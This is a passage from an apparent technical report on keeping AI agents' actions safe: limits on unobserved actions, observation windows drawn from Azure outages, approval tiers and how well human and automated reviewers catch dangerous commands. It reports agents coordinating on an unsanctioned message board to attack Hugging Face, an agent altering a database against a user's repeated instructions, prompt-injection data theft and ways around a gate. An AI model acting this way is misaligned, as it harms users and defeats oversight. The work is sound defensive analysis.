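At a limit of 5,000, about 63 of the 100 wronged owners would have complained by the end of the first 14-day wait. That should be enough to reveal the faulty rule, if someone is looking for a pattern, and stopping then would spare the other 3,900 owners. But at that limit the whole clean-up would take a year and a half, which is a long time. To shorten it, the company could start with a low limit and raise it as batches turn out well, and it may not need to wait the full 14 days each time.

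A limit on unobserved actions restricts an agent more when faults take longer to appear. If an agent makes 6,000 edits an hour and any fault shows within five minutes, only about 500 edits are unobserved at any moment, so a limit of 5,000 would never hold it up. If faults in deletions take 14 days to show, staying under the same limit by controlling speed alone would mean allowing no more than about 357 deletions a day, although the agent can make 144,000. If no sign of a fault could ever appear, an action would never leave the count, and the gate would eventually stop the agent.

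An action should leave the count after a waiting period only if someone watched for problems during that period. If complaints about deletions go to an inbox that nobody reads, the deletions still count as unobserved after 14 days.

### Limits across many agents

All of these limits fail if they apply to each agent separately. If 40 agents are each allowed 5,000 unobserved deletions, the company could lose all 200,000 accounts in 50 minutes without any agent exceeding its limit.

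Agents may also work together when their operator expects them to work alone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it doesn't show which limits would have prevented the attack. But it does show that an operator can't assume agents in separate sandboxes will act independently.

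Agents also start other agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget that passes down such a chain. The operator gives each resource a value between 0 and 1 for its contribution to blast radius and sets a ceiling for the session. An agent may act on a resource only if

value of the resource ≤ ceiling − budget already used.

For instance, an agent that has used 0.7 of a 1.0 ceiling can no longer touch a resource rated 0.4. A sub-agent starts with its parent's used budget counted against it, and its ceiling and permissions can't exceed the parent's. Muruaga proves from these rules that an agent further down the chain can never reach more than the one that started it. The proof doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, so the operator still has to get them right.

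An allowance passed down to sub-agents limits each line of delegation separately. If an agent with 1,000 deletions left starts ten sub-agents and gives each a copy of that allowance, together they can make 10,000 deletions. To stay within 1,000, the sub-agents would have to draw on one shared count. The gate must also reserve part of the allowance before a call runs. Otherwise, two agents could both see that 100 deletions remain and each make 100.

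Muruaga's gate keeps its record for only one session, so an agent that splits a job across several sessions starts each with a fresh budget. Muruaga tried 24 attacks designed to get around the gate, and only this one worked. The account clean-up could get around the budget in the same way by accident if a scheduler restarts the agent every night.

The gate also made agents less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person approved the calls that needed approval, and 13.9 points fewer when the gate refused those calls. It's unclear how much of this loss came from the budget, because the gate also checks for prohibited combinations of actions and departures from the stated task.

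For the account clean-up, the simplest solution is to attach the count to the customer database instead of to any agent or session. Every deletion then draws on the same allowance, whether it comes from one agent, forty agents or a forgotten script. But one runaway agent can use up the allowance and block everyone else's legitimate work, so the company may want to reserve a share for each team. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes coordinating such budgets across agents, tools and tasks, without making them so rigid that they hinder useful work, as an open problem. A shared count on one database is much easier to build, but it covers only that database. An agent that deletes an account, cancels the subscription through a payment company and emails the owner has affected three systems, and each would need its own limit.

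## Waiting for effects to appear before going further

A limit on unobserved actions depends on an accurate estimate of how long their effects take to appear. If the estimate is too short, the agent or the rollout continues before the harm appears. Microsoft had this problem on 29 October 2025, when a faulty configuration passed every health check in a staged rollout of Azure Front Door and then crashed servers around the world.

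### The Azure Front Door outage

Front Door runs at more than 210 sites. When a customer changes a setting, every site needs the new configuration, and before the outage Microsoft aimed to deliver it within 5 to 10 minutes. Tiwari and colleagues describe a protection system, ConfigShield, that released each configuration to a canary and then to growing waves of servers. A new stage could begin only if error rates and response times stayed within strict limits in both the current stage and the one before it.

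The faulty configuration got through in five steps:

1. A sequence of customers' changes, handled by two versions of Microsoft's control software, produced incompatible data. The changes themselves were valid, according to a customer's summary of Microsoft's findings, Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025).
2. The servers in each stage loaded the new configuration, started using it for new requests and reported success.
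3. Error rates and response times looked normal, so the rollout continued to every site.
4. When the rollout finished, the system saved the faulty configuration as the "last known good" copy, which it keeps for automatic rollbacks.
5. A background task then cleared old configuration data from the servers' memory. A bug in how the software counted the remaining uses of that data caused the crash.

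The health checks worked as designed, but they relied on a report of success that the servers sent before the risky work was over.

ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) measured the failures from outside, starting at about 15:45 UTC. The failures had no regional pattern, and some sites kept working while their neighbours failed. Servers in many countries gave no protection, because they all received their configuration from the same system. Traffic from the failed servers moved to the healthy ones, which then slowed down or returned errors too.

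Microsoft blocked further configuration changes at 17:30, began restoring a working configuration at 17:40 and confirmed recovery at 00:05, according to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*. Tiwari and colleagues explained in March 2026 that reloading the configurations took four and a half hours because of a second defect. Each server can restart in about an hour using a local store of configurations it has already processed, but the defect made the servers discard that store and process every customer's configuration again.

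In its preliminary review, which InfoQ quotes, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let the change bypass the safety checks. In the December account, Tiwari and colleagues say the change went through the checks and passed. Closing a bypass would not fix a check that runs too early, which has to be moved later in the process. The December account is more detailed and fits the repairs Microsoft made.

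### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. The most important repair made configuration processing synchronous, so a server now finishes all the work, including the part it used to defer, before it reports success. Microsoft says this kind of fault now appears within 10 seconds at every stage.

It also added stages and lengthened the waits between them, so a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. Engineers can now return to any earlier "last known good" copy, not just the latest one. An operator designing a similar system could also wait until a configuration's observation window has ended before labeling it good.

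The longer waits were temporary. By March 2026, after Microsoft had installed the Food Taster test process on every server, a change took about 20 minutes, and Microsoft expected to reach 15 by the end of April. Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* still listed a time of up to 20 minutes that spring, while a later edition for Azure in China lists up to 15.

In a drill in January 2026, engineers introduced a faulty configuration. The test process crashed as intended, the system halted the update within about 5 seconds, and the fault did not disrupt customer traffic. Microsoft reported this result itself and had prepared for the fault, but the drill is better evidence than a design document.

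In February 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's forum whether to switch to Amazon's competing service because clearing outdated pages from Front Door had become so slow (Mustafaev, 2026). A moderator replied that it took 20 to 45 minutes and that there was no official date for a return to the old speed. According to the later FAQ, clearing pages takes about 10 minutes, and a second change waits in a queue until the first has finished, so two in quick succession take about half an hour.

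A longer wait alone would have caught the October fault only if the background task had run before the wait ended. Running the task synchronously removed that uncertainty, and the waits could then be shortened.

### Holds and observation windows

A gate can make an agent wait before an action has any effect or after it has affected a small group, and people can learn different things from each wait.

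A hold delays an action before it has any effect, which gives people time to find mistakes in the plan, notice that circumstances have changed or object. If the company schedules the account deletions two weeks ahead, some owners may log in in the meantime, and a colleague may spot a paying customer on the list. But a hold cannot show what the deletions will do, because the agent hasn't deleted anything yet. Holding the Azure configuration for a day before loading it would also have revealed nothing about the crash.

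An observation window, which operators call bake time, is a required wait between one stage of an action and the next. It can reveal effects that nobody predicted, but the people in the first stage bear any harm.

A hold helps most when someone has a reason to look and a way to object. Owners of dormant accounts rarely log in, so a two-week hold without notice would spare few accounts. Emailing each owner about the hold could spare many more.

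Deleting an account with a restore period combines an observation window with a hold. The owner loses access immediately, which starts the window, but the permanent erasure is delayed.

### The chance of seeing a mistake

How long a window should last depends on how many people the first stage affects. Suppose the agent deletes *n* accounts and waits for a time *w*. Let *q* be the share of deletions that are wrong and *F*(*w*) the share of wronged owners who complain within that time. Any one deletion then leads to a complaint within the window with probability *qF*(*w*), and the chance of at least one complaint is

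1 − (1 − *qF*(*w*))ⁿ.

In the accounts example, *q* is 0.02 and *F*(*w*) is 1 − e^(−*w*/14), with *w* in days. With 100 accounts and a one-day window, *F*(1) is 0.069, so the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.069)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

The table gives the chance for other groups and windows.

| Accounts deleted | Expected wrong deletions | 1 day | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 55% | 72% | 83% |
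| 300 | 6 | 34% | 91% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Deleting 1,000 accounts gives slightly better odds after one day than deleting 100 gives after two weeks, but it leads to about 20 expected wrong deletions instead of 2.

Waiting longer can't fully make up for a small group. With 100 accounts, the chance of detecting a wrong deletion never exceeds 87%, however long the company waits, because there is a 13% chance that the group contains no wrong deletions.

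The chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of complaints by the end of the window, *nqF*(*w*). When that number is 3, the chance of at least one complaint is about 95%. To reach it, the company has to make

*nq* = 3/*F*(*w*)

wrong deletions on average. That is about 44 with a one-day window, 8 with a week and 5 with two weeks. The error rate does not appear on the right-hand side. A rarer mistake needs a larger group to reveal it, but about the same number of people are wronged along the way.

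Silence during a short window is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the company initially thinks the rule is equally likely to be perfect or to be wrong for 2% of accounts. If it deletes 100 accounts and hears nothing for a day, the probability that the rule is faulty falls only from 50% to 47%. After 14 days of silence, it falls to 22%.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the deletions are independent, which isn't true if the mistakes cluster. If one reseller owns 20 of the wrongly deleted accounts, it will probably complain once rather than 20 times. Choosing the accounts at random also matters, because a first group from a single region could miss mistakes that affect only another region.

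The formula also assumes that the company knows the delay. If complaints take 60 days on average instead of 14, the chance of a complaint from 100 accounts within two weeks falls from 72% to 34%. For a new kind of action, an agent's operator will usually have no records to estimate the delay from. It is then safer to base the first window on the slowest plausible effect, such as a monthly bill, and shorten it once real complaints have come in.

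One complaint may also not be enough to make anyone stop the job. Companies receive mistaken complaints, and a support worker may restore the account and close the case. Suppose the company investigates the rule only after a third complaint. With 1,000 accounts, the chance of receiving at least three complaints within one day is 16%, compared with 75% for at least one. Within seven days, the chance of at least three is 98.5%, so a week's wait works whether the company investigates after one complaint or three.

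The company might therefore delete a random 1,000 accounts and wait a week. If no problems appear, it could delete another 10,000 and wait two weeks before deleting the rest. The second stage is meant to catch rarer mistakes. If the rule were wrong for only one account in 5,000, the group of 10,000 would contain two wrong deletions on average, and the chance of a complaint within two weeks would be 72%. If the company missed that mistake, it would go on to delete about 38 more accounts wrongly.

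This plan takes about three weeks, while a constant limit of 5,000 unobserved deletions would take a year and a half. But it depends on the first two groups resembling the remaining 189,000 accounts. If they don't, the plan lacks the protection that the constant limit would provide.

### A wait can miss the conditions that cause the fault

Waiting reveals a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the wait. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a December 2025 change to how the company configured the databases behind Privileged Identity Management, a service administrators use to activate special access rights. The rollout began on 15 December and passed through several stages with every measurement healthy. It reached a busier stage at 22:08 UTC on Friday 19 December, and customers began to see failures at 08:05 on Monday, about 58 hours later.

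A two-day observation window would have ended before the first failure. The change made each request take more processing, and under sustained load the service ran out of database connections. Light weekend traffic probably hid the problem, though Microsoft mentions only the load. For a service that people use mainly at work, the window should include a busy weekday, however long it is.

The delay also made the cause harder to find. Engineers began reversing the change more than eight hours after the first failures, and even then they had not connected the failures to the change. Microsoft has since planned a tool to help engineers link late failures to earlier configuration changes. A gate could similarly keep a list of agents' actions still under observation and show it to anyone investigating a fault.

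Some delayed effects are scheduled for a specific date. In February 2025, Microsoft created access keys for services in Azure in China and Azure Government, two separate versions of its cloud, and mistakenly set them to renew automatically. On 8 December, the renewals cut off the system that customers use to manage their services, first in China and later that day in Azure Government. No practical waiting period would have lasted from February until December, but a search for scheduled events could have found both renewals.

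The failure in China could have been a warning for Azure Government. Microsoft says its engineers discussed whether other clouds were at risk but didn't understand the cause well enough to act in time. An observation window therefore needs to be long enough for problems to appear and be diagnosed.

A Microsoft 365 outage that began on 12 November 2026 may have had an even longer build-up than the December database failure. It lasted more than 12 hours, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). USBE Online's *Digital Fragility in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an explanation by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna. Microsoft had updated its network gateways worldwide in July without immediate impact. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved to the gateway that served email, while 14% of that gateway's capacity was offline. Requests then built up until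 servers stopped responding during peak hours in the United States. It isn't clear how much the July update contributed, so the case is only suggestive.

### Making effects visible sooner

An operator can sometimes trigger a delayed effect early instead of waiting for it. Azure's synchronous processing did this by running the deferred work immediately. In the accounts example, the company could run the nightly billing job on the first 1,000 accounts right after deleting them. Any wrongly cancelled subscriptions would appear in minutes instead of the next morning. This also works for monthly invoices and scheduled reports, if the company can run them for the first group alone.

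Sometimes an operator can check directly for the cause of a future failure instead of waiting for something to break. After the key failures, Microsoft planned a control that checks for recent use of a key and blocks its renewal while a service is still using it. Similarly, the account deletion tool could look for payments, open orders or shared folders, each of which suggests that someone will miss the account.

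People's reactions are harder to get early, but the company can ask for them. Suppose it emails 1,000 random owners on the list before deleting anything. About 20 of them still want their accounts, and if 40% of those 20 reply within a few days, the company can expect 8 replies. The 40% is invented, like the rest of the example. Deleting 1,000 accounts and waiting a week would produce about the same number of complaints, but it would wrong about 20 people. Even if only 10% replied to the email, the company would have an 86% chance of getting at least one reply.

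A lack of replies proves little if the addresses no longer work, which is likely for dormant accounts, so the company should count how many messages bounce and might also phone a few owners. Asking "Do you still want this account?" will find more mistakes than sending a notice that asks for no answer.

Another option is to watch for an earlier sign of the same problem, such as an increase in failed logins to the deleted accounts. Many owners will try to log in before they complain, so this increase could reveal the mistake days earlier.

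An early sign can mislead in either direction. Criminals trying out stolen passwords also cause failed logins, so failed logins could rise even when the deletion rule is correct. An owner who uses an account only to store old photographs might not log in for a year, so failed logins could stay low even when the rule is wrong. Comparing the deleted accounts with similar ones that the agent has not deleted helps with the first problem but not the second.

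The action can even suppress the sign that something went wrong. If customers have to log in to reach the complaint form, deleting their accounts by mistake also removes their usual way of complaining, so the company would see fewer complaints.

In both Microsoft failures, a reasonable early sign did not reveal the fault. At Front Door, error rates and response times stayed normal until the background task ran. In the December database change, a safeguard was meant to limit traffic when the number of requests rose too high, but it never engaged because each request took more work while their number stayed normal.

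An operator can test its monitoring before relying on it, much as Microsoft does in its drills. For example, a company that deletes accounts could deliberately delete a few belonging to staff who have agreed to behave like ordinary customers, and check whether its monitoring detects the mistakes. If it doesn't, a lack of alerts about other accounts is weak evidence that those were handled correctly.

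### How long large operators wait

Microsoft publishes different times for different kinds of change to Front Door. Amazon engineer Clare Liguori describes the company's usual waits in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*.

| Operator and type of change | Published time |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Front Door software | Rollout over about 2 to 3 weeks |
| Microsoft, shared security data such as attack signatures | Waits of more than 12 hours during each rollout |
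| Microsoft, customers' configuration | Whole rollout in 5 to 10 minutes before the outage, about 45 minutes after it and about 20 by March 2026 |
| Amazon, typical software release | At least 1 hour after the first machine in a stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions and 2 to 4 hours after each later group |

Google's guidance on canaries sets no standard time.

The table mixes total rollout times with waits between stages, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the operators clearly roll out changes to their own software more slowly than changes that customers expect to see at once. Microsoft gave customers' configuration the least time, and both of its October outages came from that category.

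Amazon's pipelines can also require a minimum number of requests before a stage counts as healthy. This avoids approving a change after a night when hardly anyone used it. An agent's gate could similarly require, for example, that at least 500 customers have used the changed feature before the window ends.

None of these waits has a published estimate of the share of faults that appear during it, and they are designed mainly for software failures. If the company in the example copied Amazon's 12-hour wait, only 3.5% of the wronged owners would have complained by the end, compared with about 78% for a three-week wait.

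### Making an agent wait

No published product or study appears to enforce a timed observation window between stages of an agent's work and measure how much harm it prevents, though several systems come close. Cordon holds an agent's changes until the task ends, but then releases them all at once. STRATUS checks a service's health after each batch of commands, but does not wait for slower effects. Railway's 48-hour period gives customers time to reverse a deletion, but does not stop an agent from making more deletions in the meantime.

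The case for making agents wait therefore rests on experience with software releases and on calculations like the ones above. It seems strong for jobs that divide into similar parts, such as the account clean-up, but is weaker when each step differs from the last, because a good result from one step is then little evidence that the next will go well.

The service that carries out the deletions should enforce the waiting period, because the PocketOS deletion showed that an instruction to the agent is not enough. The service should also store the start time, so that neither a restart nor a second agent can shorten the wait.

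The agent can end its session after the first 1,000 deletions, and a scheduler can start a new one when the wait ends. The gate should let the new session continue only if monitoring found no problem, and should extend the wait by any days the complaints system was offline.

Waiting periods belong between stages of a job, not after every call. Waiting 15 minutes after each of 60 calls would add 15 hours, and for most routine calls the wait would reveal nothing.

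## Deciding which actions need approval and from whom

A company that has prepared ways to undo actions, limits and waiting periods still has to decide which of them each action needs and when to involve a person. The gate should use an action's blast radius, its reversibility and how long its effects take to appear to choose whether to run it, run it and notify someone, run it in stages, or ask first.

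### One table for three ratings

One way to combine the ratings is to classify the action from R0 to R4 by who can undo it, and then count how many people or records it affects.

| Who can undo it | Few affected | Many affected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo (R0) | Run | Run |
| The agent can restore the earlier state (R1) | Run and notify | Run in stages |
| The agent can compensate at a known cost (R2) | Run and notify, within an agreed budget | Run in stages, within an agreed budget |
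| Only someone else can (R3), or nobody can (R4) | Ask first | Ask first, then run in stages |

Each company has to decide how many records count as "many". For an agent with no track record, 100 would be a cautious threshold.

If a mistake could go unnoticed until the action can no longer be undone, the action belongs in the bottom row, whatever its class. For an action that runs in stages, the time a mistake could take to appear determines how long to wait between stages. Some large actions can't run in stages, such as an edit to a file that every server reads, and the gate should also require approval before those.

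Averaging an action's ratings can hide one extreme rating that should decide the case by itself. Suppose a company scores each rating from 1 (mild) to 10 (severe). Emailing one client's contract to a stranger might score 1 for blast radius, 10 for reversibility and 1 for delay, while refunding 50 customers for a late delivery might score 4 on all three. Both average 4, so no threshold on the average can separate them, although the company could reasonably let the agent make the refunds on its own and should never let it send the contract unattended. Multiplying the scores is worse, because it rates the refunds (64) as more severe than the contract (10).

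Taking the highest score would flag the contract, but it would also stop an agent from filing a document, because a misfiled document might go unnoticed for a year. That delay does little harm if the agent can still move the document when someone notices.

### How published schemes compare

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a similar scheme with three tiers in its advice on building agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway outside the agent.

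These tiers match three of the four outcomes in the table. AWS has no tier for running an action in stages, so a large but reversible change either runs all at once or waits for a person to approve it, and that person may be no better than the agent at foreseeing a slow effect. AWS also sorts actions only by impact and reversibility, so a deletion that can be undone for 48 hours could count as reversible even if mistakes take two weeks to appear.

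Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers broader guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". It suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
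- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

The second item supports putting sent email in the bottom row of the table. The third covers a case the table would miss, where an action is small and reversible but still a sign that the agent has gone wrong. IMDA's list of risk factors includes reversibility and the scope of an agent's actions, but not the delay before a mistake appears. IMDA also recommends rolling out the agent itself gradually, rather than each large action it takes.

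One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

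Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible and lets the agent handle them. Waghmare and Sufi put access changes in R3, which seems safer, because someone given access by mistake can read confidential files before the next audit. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 on software licences but no error rates.

### What an approver needs to see

Someone asked to approve the PocketOS deletion would have seen a one-line web request. To judge it, they would have needed to know what the request would delete and who could restore what was lost.

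IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. One of its examples is Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup command, it tells the user where the copy will go and that the original will not change.

AWS recommends that approval requests include a description of the action, an assessment of its impact, a history of what the agent has done and the agent's reasoning. Including the reasoning is questionable, because an agent that has made a mistake may give a persuasive reason for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. It did worse on a test set of real dangerous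 actions when it was shown both the explanations and the results.

That test did not involve human reviewers, but they may be just as easy to persuade. An approval request should therefore begin with facts from the systems involved: how many records the action affects, who can undo it and for how long, and when a mistake would become noticeable. Any reasoning from the agent should come last and be clearly labelled.

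### Tying the approval to the exact action

An approval can also fail if the agent then does something slightly different. In the Replit case of July 2025, the customer had repeatedly told the agent to leave the code alone, and nobody saw the exact database change before it ran. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture for programmers, uses the case to introduce a stricter procedure:

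1. The agent prepares the complete request without running it. The request names the operation, its targets, the new values, the timing and the conditions that must hold.
2. The gate computes a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. A person approves that digest. The approval records who gave it, expires after a set time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and contains a random number that the gate will accept only once.
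4. Immediately before running the action, the gate checks the digest, the expiry time, the random number and the conditions.
5. Afterwards, the system records what happened and checks it against the real world, because the agent's own report is not evidence.

The lecture illustrates this with an agent that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The approval covers the student, the opening and closing times and a fingerprint of the questions, on the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. If a question changes after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent has to stop and prepare a new request. It has to do the same if the student has already started the quiz.

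The random number stops an agent restored from a checkpoint from reusing an old approval, as in the token attack Zheng and colleagues tested.

CodeBuddy's approvals are looser than those tied to a digest, where any difference stops the action. Permission to edit files lasts for a session, and permission for a shell command can become permanent for a project. A monitor triggers another approval request if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as a download command that now also writes a file. This approach causes fewer interruptions, but it works only if the monitor detects the suspicious version.

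### Approving a plan instead of each call

Exact approval of every call is impractical for a large job. If the agent in the accounts example deletes one account per call and a person spends ten seconds on each, approving all 200,000 deletions would take about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. That person also couldn't tell from any of the requests that the rule for choosing accounts was wrong.

A reviewer can instead approve a bounded plan that lists the targets, the permitted operations, the stages and waits, and the assumptions behind them. The digest then covers the whole plan. The gate allows calls that match the plan and stops the job if a call falls outside it or an assumption fails.

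A user can approve a goal without approving the agent's plan for reaching it. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A plan would have listed the branches by name and location for the user to approve first.

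People may also examine plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. But most single actions are harmless, and users may reject a plan just to improve it, so the difference doesn't prove that they examine plans more carefully. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a plan before approving it, which would make that kind of rejection unnecessary.

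The main danger of approving a plan is that one careless decision covers the whole job, so the plan needs stopping conditions that a program can check, such as "Stop when support records a third complaint about a deleted account." "Stop if anything looks wrong" is too vague.

A bounded plan also suits some tasks better than others. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault can't list its calls in advance, so the company has to give it narrow permissions and approve the riskier calls individually.

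### When harmless calls add up to a leak

An agent can leak a customer's file by reading it and then opening a web address with the file's contents in it, which sends them to whoever runs the site. A gate that checks each call separately may classify both as harmless reads, because neither changes anything.

Waghmare and Sufi built a session guard to catch such sequences. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from the AgentDojo and τ²-bench benchmarks through the guard and simpler rules. An attack using planted instructions had succeeded in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could identify the call that carried out the attack in 29 of those.

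| Rule | Attack calls held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Distinguish reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard held 11 more attack calls than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests in harmless runs. But all 11 depend on treating a web visit as a possible way to send data out. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard and the rule held the same number of attack calls.

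Putting every web visit in R4 also held all 29 attack calls. It produced 1,911 requests in harmless runs, seven more than the guard did. On these recordings, most of the benefit came from recognising that opening a page can disclose data, and remembering earlier reads added little. Memory might save more requests for an agent that browses many pages before it reads anything private.

The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 calls or what the agent would have done next. All the runs used one old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 29 cases include only those the researchers could trace to a particular call. The results still justify an exception to the top row of the decision table. A call that can send data outside the company should not run unattended after the agent has read private data, even if the tool is supposed to be read-only.

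The guard would also interrupt people often. It averaged about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without one.

### How carefully people approve

In its February 2026 data, Anthropic found that people approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

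Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a rule requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that monitoring prevents harm. Claude classified the reasons people gave for interrupting it. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Interrupting also works only if the action takes long enough for someone to react, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

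Users approve nearly every request they see. Anthropic put the share at 93% in its first account of the automated reviewer and at 97% in August 2026. Most requests are for routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

An experiment Anthropic reported in August gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

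The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own database would probably do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask people rarely.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that they rarely see a bad request. To find out which, a company can occasionally insert a fake dangerous request, as the experiment did, and make sure the command can't run.

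### How well an automated reviewer does

Anthropic's automated reviewer decides in two stages. A quick first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the false alarms. Reading files and editing files inside the project skip the reviewer altogether. Anthropic's first account gives these error rates:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real dangerous actions missed (52 tested) | Simulated data thefts missed (1,000 tested) |
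|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it applied the approval for one action to a similar action later. Tying each approval to an exact action would address this, because the gate would no longer have to infer consent from the conversation.

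In the August experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and refused only 6 commands that the reviewer allowed. Together they would have caught 943, so adding a tester would have raised the share by about half a percentage point. A person with better information than the reviewer might add much more.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences in the users and their work.

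When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over, and if nobody is there to ask, the program ends. In August 2026, Anthropic made the reviewer the default for new sessions on several plans, but it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how the testers performed, that advice makes most sense when requests for these checks are rare and include the facts a person needs to judge them.

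### Choosing the approver

The UT Austin lecture reserves its strictest control, approval by two people or an emergency procedure, for irreversible and destructive actions such as deleting data. A second signature adds less than it appears to. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%.

In practice, the second reviewer may also trust the first.

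What approvers know probably matters more than how many there are. IMDA advises choosing reviewers with enough expertise to evaluate the action. For a deletion, one approver should know who depends on the data, and another should be the person who would have to restore it. The person who requested the job should not be the only approver, because they may share any mistaken assumption behind it.

Amazon now requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. The change reportedly followed a series of outages in its online shop. Citing the Financial Times, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company held a mandatory meeting about the outages on 10 March. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted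 changes among the incidents' features.

These reports all rely on the Financial Times, which saw internal documents. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* quotes a company statement that describes the meeting as normal business and does not mention the rule. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* cites Amazon as saying that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause of that one. The new rule and the claim that AI caused most of the outages are therefore both plausible but unconfirmed.

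As reported, the rule depends on who made a change and with what tools, not on what the change could affect. A junior engineer who used AI to correct a label would need approval, but the rule would not cover a handwritten edit to a global setting. The rule would also give senior engineers more to review, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as requests piled up.

An approver may also be unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. IMDA recommends refusing the action if nobody can review it. Refusal is usually the right default, but the plan should include a way to leave the system in a usable state if the job is already half finished.

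### Overriding a gate that worked

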